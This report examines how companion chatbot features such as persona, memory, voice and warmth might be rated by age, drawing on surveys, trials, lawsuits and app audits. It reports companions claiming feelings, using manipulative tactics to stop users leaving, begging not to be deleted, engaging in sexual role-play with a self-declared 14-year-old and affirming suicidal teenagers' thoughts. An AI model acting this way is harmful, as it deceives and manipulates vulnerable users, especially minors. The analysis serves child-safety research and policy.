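# Age and risk ratings for companion features in AI products

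## Companion features and what it means to rate them by age

An age rating states the youngest age for which someone has judged a product suitable. Films, video games and phone apps carry such ratings, and most countries set age limits on alcohol, tobacco and some medicines. Lawmakers, child-safety groups and AI companies are now deciding whether companion chatbots need something similar. A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship over many sessions. Well-known examples are Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. One way to rate them would be to assign a tier to each feature that makes a product seem like a person or a partner, such as a fixed character or a memory of the user. Each tier is a risk class with its own rule, such as open to all, parental consent required, or adults only.

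### An ordinary session

Suppose a user opens a companion app, in which a large language model, a program that predicts likely text, generates everything a character says. The user picked this character a month ago, and its name, portrait, dry sense of humour and job in a bookshop have stayed the same since. Its first message asks about the chemistry test the user mentioned on Tuesday. When the user types that it went badly, the character replies with sympathy and says it worried about the test all day. The user switches to a call, and a synthetic voice continues in the same manner for half an hour. When they say goodnight, the voice answers "I'll miss you". The next afternoon, while the app is closed, the user gets a notification in the character's name asking what they had for lunch. On another evening, or with another character, the conversation might be a date.

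The bookshop character is a persistent persona, meaning a named character whose traits stay the same across conversations. The remark about worrying all day is expressed emotion, meaning language or tone that presents the system as having feelings. In tests for *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, companions often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat and sleep.

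Persistent memory means using what a user said in earlier sessions to shape later ones, as with the chemistry test. Voice means synthetic speech in place of text. An unprompted message, such as the lunch notification, is one the system sends without the user writing first. In romantic role-play, the system plays the user's partner, in scenes that range from mild flirtation to explicit sex.

An operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, can quickly turn off some companion features, such as voice or notifications, for everyone under 16. Warmth is harder to control because it comes largely from training and varies from one reply to the next. The same is true of sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that serves to please the user regardless of merit. JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, points out in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that such features can create risks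 without anyone intending them. A rater can easily see whether an app has a voice mode, but has to talk to it at length to find out how much emotion it expresses.

### The feature and the product

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also have many companion features. JCOTS notes that developers of all kinds now train models towards a particular character. Anthropic says it wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, but hopes they will not see more in it than there is. A 2026 Virginia bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained relationship by retaining earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions and keeping up personal dialogue. An assistant that has memory switched on and often asks follow-up questions comes close to meeting that definition.

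People also use general-purpose assistants as companions. JCOTS cites a 2025 survey of British 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used a companion and ChatGPT was the preferred one, at 78%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. Some writers therefore define the category by use alone. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, counts any chatbot that can serve for companionship or emotional support. JCOTS goes further and concludes that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use that way has no policy benefit.

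That conclusion seems too strong given JCOTS's own evidence. JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. The assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companions 22.2% of the time. The assistants referred the supposed teenager to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, and the companions in 11.1%. So how a company markets its chatbot does help predict how the chatbot will behave, even if the underlying technology is the same.

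A system can rate the product, the feature, or both. A product rating is easy to print on a store page, but it misses companionship that takes place inside a homework tool. A feature rating covers the behaviour in any product. It also lets operators offer different versions of a product to different ages instead of shutting young users out. Google, for example, already builds limits into its chatbot for minors against simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion. But rating features requires someone to decide how much memory or warmth counts as a companion feature.

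### How many teenagers use them

The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media survey (Robb and Mann, 2025), which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, 52% did so a few times a month or more, and 13% did so daily. A few months later, the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reported that 64% used any AI chatbot, a smaller share for a broader category, and that about three in ten used one daily.

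Question wording probably explains much of this. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters" and excluded homework helpers, but said that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used as a companion. Education Week (2025) reported that Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models underneath them, though he thought the true number was still large. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether teenagers ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", which mixes assistants and companions.

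Two censuses extend the data to children as young as nine. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) used assistants as its examples of chatbots and named no companion app. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) counted chatbots and companions together and asked about free time.

| Survey | When | Ages | What it counted | Share |
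| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robb and Mann | April–May 2025 | 13–17 | Companions, including assistants used as companions | 72% ever |
| Pew Research Center | September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Any AI chatbot | 64% |
| Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 9–17 | Chatbots, with assistants as the examples | 67% ever |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Published October 2026 | 9–17 | Chatbots and companions together | 65% ever; 77% of teenagers |

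None of these totals covers only the apps that companies sell as companions. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports Pew's breakdown by product, which comes closer. In it, 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. The Character.AI figure leaves out other companion apps, such as Replika and Nomi. It also predates November 2025, when Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, as Robb notes in a later presentation.

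Use for companionship is more common than that, though estimates vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Robb and Mann found that 33% used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship, including 8% for romance or flirting, while 46% saw them as a tool or program. In the March 2026 census, 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. That is about 35% and 44% of everyone in those age groups, roughly three times Pew's figure for emotional support. Growth over half a year may explain some of the gap, but "discussing your feelings or personal problems" is also a looser description than getting support.

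The highest numbers come from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. The survey found that 90% had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety (reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

Most of these young people have not replaced their friends with AI. Only 5% in the March 2026 census would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, and 80% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's sample spent more time with friends than with companions. But the reach of a rating depends heavily on whether it applies to apps or features. A rule for dedicated companion apps would have affected perhaps a tenth of American teenagers in late 2025, while a rule for companion features could affect most of them.

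### The parts of a rating system

Every rating system starts with criteria that count for or against a product. For a companion feature, these might include claiming to have feelings or sending unprompted messages. Tests then establish whether, and how strongly, a product meets each criterion. A rule turns the results into age tiers, which requires someone to decide, for example, that persistent memory is acceptable at 13 but romantic role-play is not acceptable before 18. The rater may be a public body, an industry board, an outside charity or the developer filling in a form. A gate applies the rating by checking users' ages and acting on the result. The system also needs a way to revise ratings because, unlike a film, a companion product can change after it is rated, such as when an operator replaces the model behind a character overnight.

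The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of companions has several of these parts. Its criteria are eight principles for AI. Its testers talked with the products and found, among other things, that companions discouraged users from listening to worried friends and joined in sexual role-play. The Institute placed companions in its "unacceptable" tier and recommended that nobody under 18 use them. The assessment has no gate, so a 14-year-old who has never heard of the Institute will not notice the rating.

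The rule that assigns ages rests on the assumption that age is a good enough stand-in for vulnerability. Some evidence supports this. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted advice from companions, against 20% of older teenagers. But the American Psychological Association, which JCOTS quotes, warns that age is not a reliable marker of maturity and that adolescents react to the same material in very different ways. Loneliness is one such difference. In the March 2026 census, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings with AI, against 31% of those who rarely or never did. That gap is wider than the one between 13- to 15-year-olds and 16- to 17-year-olds, and an age limit does not address it.

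An 18 rating on a product can be an advisory label, a restriction that a parent can lift, or a prohibition. The Institute's rating is advisory, so a parent or teenager may ignore it. Google uses a restriction for children under 13, who can use its chatbot only through Family Link, its parental-control service, where a parent can turn access on or off. Character.AI prohibits open-ended chat for minors, which leaves the family no choice. Both companies adopted these rules voluntarily, but a legislature can also impose them, as China, New York and California did in different ways in 2026. How binding a rule is in practice depends on how the provider checks age, and a prohibition that relies on users to declare their own age works much like an advisory label. Most chatbots' terms of service set a minimum age of 13, and many providers rely mainly on the age that a user declares at sign-up, according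 to Olunrewaju.

Existing systems follow two models. In the media model, examiners watch a film or a developer answers questions about a game, and the resulting rating is mostly advice to parents. Nobody has to show that a film rated 15 harms the 12-year-olds who see it. In the drug model, the maker must produce evidence about a drug's effects before selling it, and a regulator decides whether that evidence is good enough. Buyers get the drug through a doctor or pharmacist, and permission to sell it can be changed or withdrawn after reports of side effects. Drug scheduling, which sorts substances into legal classes partly by their potential for abuse, is a related system. Companion chatbots fit neither model well. Examiners can't review everything a chatbot will say, as they can with a film, because it generates new content for each user. JCOTS finds that commercial chatbots lack independent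 safety testing and incident reporting, so applying the drug model would mean building both almost from nothing.

Any rating system, whichever model it follows, can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. One is that operators, shops or users don't follow the rules. The early signs for chatbots are poor. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds, including 36% of nine-year-olds, have used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Some of those children will have had a parent's permission through a service like Family Link, so the figure overstates the breaches by an unknown amount.

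Another test of a rating system is whether people can game it by satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. An operator might relabel a companion as a writing aid, or tone down a character for the week it is evaluated. A user might borrow an older sister's account.

The remaining test is whether harm falls, and it is the hardest to apply. A system could have perfect compliance and no gaming and still not reduce harm, if the features it restricts were not the ones doing damage or if young users moved to something worse. In the JED Foundation's survey, students who used AI when in distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. But Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that it is impossible to tell from the data whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distressed students seek out chatbots. If the link is mostly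 due to distressed students seeking out chatbots, an age limit could sharply cut teenage use without reducing distress.

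## What is known about the effects of each feature

A rater who puts voice in a stricter tier than memory is claiming that voice does more harm to otherwise similar users. Setting a minimum age of 16 for voice also implies that it does more harm at 14 than at 17. Randomised trials give the best evidence on such claims because researchers assign features at random, so the groups should not differ on average in any other way. Several large trials of companion features now exist, but nearly all their participants were adults. The closest equivalent for minors is an experiment in which 11- to 15-year-olds read chatbot conversations but did not talk to a chatbot themselves.

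### Voice

The main trial of voice came from researchers at MIT and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so had a stake in the result. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations with it. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use, which means compulsive use that damages other parts of life. Neither voice nor conversation type had a significant effect on any of the four.

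A companion paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports more favourable results for voice. After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, it links both voice modes to less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. But people who spent longer with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than text users.

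Adjusting for hours of use makes these results less reliable. The researchers assigned participants to voice or text, but participants chose how long to chat, and the voice may have influenced that choice. Suppose only the loneliest text users chat for an hour a day, while nearly all voice users do. Comparing hour-a-day users would then make voice look beneficial even if it helped no one. The unadjusted comparison, which showed no difference, is safer to rely on.

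The companion paper also reports that people who began with high dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. That could matter for vulnerable users, but it is a subgroup result, and the researchers measured "initial" dependence at the end of the first week, when the voice might already have had an effect. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, so much of what the trial measured may have been the effect of novelty. The trial also didn't test the voice of a character the user has known for a year.

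### Persona, warmth and expressed emotion

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most informative trial of any companion feature. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied how warm a model was by using a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Adding a multiple of the vector makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the model show less. The trait was "relationship-seeking", which combined humour and personality with simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

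The team made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, ranging from cold and formal (a multiplier of −1) to very warm (+1). Each of 2,028 British adults, a sample representative of the census, talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

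Warm versions produced more attachment than cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher and feeling understood was 10 points higher. Intentions to seek AI companionship in the future rose by nearly 6 points. People also found the warm versions more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can come to want a drug more while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants as following that pattern. They estimate that one extra person would show it for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers over four weeks, which falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

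The trial found almost no difference in mental health between people who used warm and cold versions. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a sizeable average effect, good or bad, over a month. People did feel slightly better straight after talking with a warm version, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

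On the dose curve, attachment peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and fell at 1.0, apparently because very effusive models put people off. A rating system that put more human-like products in stricter tiers would therefore give its strictest tier to a style that created less attachment than a moderately warm one. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, closer to the attachment peak than to either extreme.

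The trial also can't show which components of warmth had the largest effects, because they all increased and decreased together. Most of the effect might come from simulated emotion or from personality. The researchers did not set out to vary sycophancy, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of a chatbot that agrees with everything.

The experiment with minors has a similar limitation. For *I am here for you* (2025), psychologists Kim, Xie and Yang of the University of Denver and Ewha Womans University recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each person read two short conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used a "relational" style, telling the pupil that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it used a "transparent" style, mentioning that AI has no feelings and giving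 similar advice in a more neutral tone. The survey took about 15 minutes.

Of the adolescents who stated a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53% still picked the relational chatbot, which claimed to care, while 29% picked the transparent one. Adolescents rated emotional closeness at 3.6 out of 5 for the relational style and 2.8 for the transparent one. They also found the relational chatbot more human-like and trusted it somewhat more. The difference in perceived helpfulness was not statistically significant, which gives some reason to think that a chatbot can be useful to a 13-year-old without claiming affection.

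Kim and colleagues also found that adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety. Their anxiety averaged 51, compared with 45 for those who preferred the transparent style, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Symptoms of depression did not differ significantly. These findings show who likes the style, but not whether weeks of use would help or hurt them. A reader's reaction to ten lines of someone else's chat may also poorly predict what happens in a relationship.

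### Memory

Memory has had little effect in trials, although legal definitions of companion chatbots often mention it. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations and others a model without it. Participants clearly noticed the difference, rating how much the model remembered at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory did not make the model more likeable or engaging, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. It moved people's view of the AI from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14 for warmth.

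One reason may be that a warm tone makes a model seem to have memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised. If so, an operator that turned memory off for minors but left the tone unchanged might change their experience less than expected. The study also covered only four weeks of ten-minute chats, and memory could matter far more after a year.

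*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines teenagers' overreliance on AI companions through users' own descriptions. Users reported problematic attachment and disruption to school and social life. Many feltguilt, obligation or grief, as they might in a human relationship, even though they knew the companion was artificial. This suggests that rules that rely on reminding users they are talking to a machine may not work well. The paper recommends letting users control what a companion remembers. However, these accounts can't show how common overreliance is, or whether the same users would have become less attached to a companion without memory.

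Memory could also protect users by letting a chatbot connect a vague remark with a mention of self-harm a week earlier.

### Attempts to keep the user talking

Some companions resist when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies to goodbye messages, 200 from each of six apps including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Human coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, which included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions and ignoring the goodbye.

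These replies show how the apps behave, but not how a teenager would respond, because no person was on the other end. There is a case for restricting such tactics even if they turn out not to harm mental health. A user who has decided to stop gains little from a chatbot that carries on as if they hadn't said so. An operator can remove this behaviour without removing anything the user asked for, and few other companion features could be given up with so little loss.

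People find it hard to part from an AI even without such tricks. At the end of the British trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as in a separate group who had talked with an AI only once.

Some evidence suggests that companions are not unusually habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of companion use with word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the results, gives the sample size as 183 and reports no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, researchers had asked the companion users to chat, and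 people who seek out a companion themselves may differ a great deal from them.

### Benefits, including for lonely users

Companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after each daily session with a chatbot. Their average rating was 36.6 before a session and about 7.6 points lower afterward. Participants had expected a smaller benefit. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring.

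There is less evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness for longer periods. At the University of British Columbia, researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they had never met, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Loneliness among those who texted a person fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The trial is more relevant to age limits than most because the students were only slightly older than the teenagers a limit would cover.

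Tools built for wellbeing have a somewhat better record. A trial at several institutions, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), found tiny gains (0.04 standard deviations) in positive mood, calm and wellbeing from an AI app that people used for about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, rates the evidence for structured therapeutic chatbots as stronger than that for companions, but warns against applying the evidence for therapeutic chatbots to companions.

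Average effects near zero could hide large benefits for isolated people, but the findings cited here conflict, and all are correlational. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the loneliest. A Stanford study of Character.AI users instead suggests that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with small social networks, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness at the next survey, but also more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

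The evidence that companions benefit isolated teenagers comes mostly from users' own reports. Users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described comfort and recognition as well as dependence, and they used companions to explore their identity and rehearse relationships. A teenager who can't ask about sexuality at home might highly value being able to do this with a companion, but a loneliness scale probably wouldn't measure that benefit.

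Whether a chatbot looks helpful depends heavily on what it is compared with. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that we should judge a chatbot's effect on people against whatever they would otherwise have been doing. The British Columbia trial compared the chatbot with a willing human correspondent whom the researchers supplied, but an age limit doesn't give a teenager anyone to talk to. A 14-year-old shut out of a companion app might call a friend, scroll through videos alone, or move to an app with fewer safeguards, and no trial has measured which of these happens.

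### Heavy use and lonely users

Much of the alarm about companions comes from studies in which heavy users are worse off. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial randomised the version but not the hours of use, so heavier use may have led to worse outcomes, or people who were doing worse may have used the chatbot more. The JED Foundation's survey leaves the same uncertainty.

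Following people over time helps a little in telling whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and the results depended on the measure used. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict disconnection. The researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*.

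In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a product built around personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the first survey tended to remain so, and people who were still heavy users at the second had lower wellbeing. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

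The estimated indirect effects were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced in-person contact or a lack of contact led people to use the chatbot. 63% of the original sample dropped out, and heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can't recover what the missing people would have reported.

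*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from an overlapping team, avoids the problem of self-selection by taking AI away from people who already use it. The trial recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States and blocked more than thirty AI assistants on their computers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the control group. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after they got AI back, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group, though only 442 people answered that survey.

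The result is especially relevant to a rating system because about 84% of participants used AI most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their written answers, some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. If an ordinary assistant can reduce human contact by being useful, limiting companion features would not prevent that effect. One weakness of the trial is that participants knew whether they were abstaining. Another is that all had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer a devoted companion user might refuse. The trial also doesn't suggest that heavy users are affected more, since the effect did not vary with how much time people normally spent with AI each day.

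There is less evidence about minors, and it is still emerging. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. This second effect is plausible, but the data do not establish it.

### What the lawsuits can show

Several families have sued AI companies after their teenage children died by suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025. Kim and colleagues note that the transcripts in such cases contain intimate, highly affirming language and sometimes agreement with the teenager's negative thoughts.

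Those transcripts show what a chatbot said to a child in danger more reliably than a survey could. Court proceedings can also reveal what a company knew and which safeguards it had considered. This evidence may be enough to justify a specific rule, such as requiring a chatbot to break character and offer help when a user mentions suicide, because no experiment is needed to show that encouraging suicide is wrong.

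A civil court may decide that a chatbot probably contributed to a teenager's death, but a lawsuit can't establish whether that teenager would have lived without it or how often such deaths happen. A risk rating requires that rate and a comparison with similar teenagers who did not use the product. Court cases are also selected for bad outcomes. Kirk and colleagues mention accounts of chatbots easing suicidal thoughts, and people who got through a crisis that way have no reason to sue. Transcripts can't isolate the effect of each feature either, because a teenager who talked for months with an affectionate character that remembered everything was exposed to persona, memory, expressed emotion and sycophancy at once. The OpenAI case concerns a general assistant, so a tier for dedicated companion apps would not have covered it.

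The trials found no average harm, but that is not a reason to dismiss the deaths. If a feature led to a catastrophe for one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,028 people, all using the feature, would have about a four-in-five chance of containing no such case. Among ten million users, there would be about 1,000 cases. Trials of this size can measure small changes in average loneliness, but they can hardly detect rare disasters, especially when researchers monitor participants for their safety, as they should.

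### An order of features, or an age line

The results support a partial ranking of the features by how much they increase attachment or dependence in adults. A warm, relationship-seeking style increases attachment, memory adds little to attachment over a month, and voice has no clear effect on dependence. The features can't be ranked by their effects on mental health or loneliness, because none had a detectable average effect on either.

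| Feature | Main study | Main result | Evidence from under-18s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice | Fang and colleagues: 981 people, four weeks | No significant effect on loneliness or dependence | None |
| Warm style, including persona and expressed emotion | Kirk and colleagues: 2,028 adults, four weeks | More attachment; no effect on mental health | Kim and colleagues: reactions to transcripts |
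| Memory | Kirk and colleagues: same trial | Slightly more friend-like; no effect on mental health | Users' accounts |
| Resisting a goodbye | *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*: 1,200 replies, six apps | Six manipulative tactics | None |

The topic of conversation may matter more than any feature. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing personal matters instead of policy raised reliance on the AI by nearly 9 points, about three times as much as a warm style did. It was also the only randomised condition that affected emotional health, which was 0.06 standard deviations lower than among people who discussed policy. This difference may not mean that the personal conversations did harm, because compared with people who had talked to an AI only once, those who discussed policy for a month improved and those who discussed personal matters stayed about the same. An operator can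 switch off a voice, but a rule against discussing feelings would cut off some of the teenagers who most need to talk.

The evidence for any particular age line is even weaker. Kim and colleagues found that younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot more, but the correlation was only −0.15, so age accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust. The adolescents' preferred chatbot style varied with anxiety and family relationships, but not significantly with demographic characteristics. Everyone in the sample was between 11 and 15, so the study provides no evidence on whether anything changes at 16 or 18. None of the experiments tested romantic role-play or unprompted messages with minors, and none isolated the effect of sycophancy.

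The main argument for an age limit is therefore about development. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a paper by Ha and colleagues on "relational displacement", in which adolescents turn to AI instead of having difficult conversations with friends, family or partners. They may then get less practice in skills that protect against later depression and loneliness. This harm would take years to appear, so a four-week trial that finds no harm is weak evidence against it. It would also be a reason for caution in the early teens, but not for setting the limit at 16 rather than 15.

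Researchers could learn more without giving companions to children who don't have them. With parental consent and outside oversight, an operator could turn off one feature, such as memory or expressions of affection, for a random half of its teenage users and compare the two groups over a school year. With enough users at each age from 13 to 17, the same trial would show whether the feature's effect changes with age.

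## Measuring how human-like a product is

Unlike a film, a chatbot has no fixed content for an examiner to review. Its replies depend on what the user writes, how long the conversation has lasted and which version of the model the operator is running, and even the same message can get different replies. A rater can therefore only sample a product's behaviour, except for features that the operator switches on or off. Researchers take these samples by hand, using the product and recording what they see, or automatically, with one model playing the user and others scoring the replies.

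### Checking the settings

The quickest check is to list the product's settings. A tester opens a new account and notes from the menus whether the product has a voice mode, remembers earlier sessions or sends unprompted messages, and which of these are on by default. Since a menu can be wrong or incomplete, the tester also tries each feature. To test memory, the tester might mention a dog's name on Monday and ask for it in a new chat on Tuesday. To test unprompted messages, the tester leaves the app closed and counts how many arrive.

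A yes-or-no checklist can still miss a lot. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), an audit of five companion apps, found that one app, Linky, sent dozens of notifications a day, and that users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. A checklist would record only that users can turn notifications off.

One feature can also change how the rest of the product behaves, which an inventory of features would not show. In tests for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, switching to voice seemed to remove the limits on teenage accounts for some testers. One character was willing to engage in sexual behaviour with a user who had said they were 14.

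### Recording a new user's experience

Rauh and colleagues started with a list of more than 130 companion apps and chose the five with the most users among those that simulate a relationship and let users customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher tested each app in three scripted rounds while recording the screen. In the first round, the researcher created an account and a character. In the second, they sent a few messages, tried memory, voice and image generation, and clicked through all the settings. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also stopped using each app for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it sent them and how it behaved when they returned.

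The team then reviewed the recordings using a template of questions, such as whether the app presents the character as having emotions or feeling hungry. In the second and third rounds, two researchers annotated each app separately, then met to merge their notes.

The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief on the audit, gives totals of 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of anthropomorphism. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users or hides information in ways that benefit the company and disadvantage the user, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X for declining.

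| App | Anthropomorphism | Dark patterns | Stereotypes and erotica |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paradot | 58 | 51 | 13 |
| Replika | 51 | 63 | 2 |
| Nomi | 25 | 50 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 19 | 53 | 3 |
| Linky | 18 | 59 | 33 |
| Total | 171 | 276 | 55 |

The largest group of anthropomorphic instances (61) implied that the character had feelings, desires or other internal states. Another 46 presented it as able to act in the physical world, for example by suggesting that it and the user go out for coffee.

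These are counts, so an app with more screens can get a higher count. Paradot's 58 doesn't make it three times as human-like as Linky. Tiers based on anthropomorphism alone would also have ranked Linky as the mildest of the five, although it had by far the most erotic content and made it hard to tell AI characters' messages from people's.

The audit also shows that much of a product's human-likeness comes from its interface rather than the language model. It attributed 67 of the 171 instances to the interface and 84 to model-generated text or images, and could not separate the two in the other 20. Replika has a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away, and Paradot's profiles list a job and a home city. A rater can check for a diary almost as easily as for a voice mode, though no settings menu would list a diary as a companion feature.

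After discussion, the annotators still disagreed about only 5 instances of anthropomorphism and 23 dark patterns. Two people working alone would record the same things less often than this suggests, because here each annotator could accept what the other had spotted. Rauh and colleagues used pairs to catch more instances and did not aim for full agreement. Some of the remaining disagreements were about where human-likeness begins, such as whether a picture of a brain beside the memory feature was too human-like.

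The script covers only a new user's first days, and many observations are based on a single message. When the researchers said they were going to delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay, while HiWaifu's sent a slightly guilt-inducing reply and then walked away. One reply from each app isn't enough to tell how often its characters respond that way.

Longer, freer testing is closer to ordinary use but makes products harder to compare. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, ran unscripted half-hour sessions over six weeks so that the chatbots could accumulate information about each user. They invented three vulnerable users and gave each one a different product: Replika, Character.AI or Snapchat's My AI. Any difference between the products could therefore be due to the invented users.

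### Letting models hold the conversations

A program can hold far more conversations than a research team and repeat them for every new version of a product. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used this method to measure 14 behaviours in four models. The behaviours fall into four groups: claims to be a person, such as having had a childhood; claims to have a body; expressions of internal states, such as desires; and relationship-building, such as empathy. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which made one of the models.

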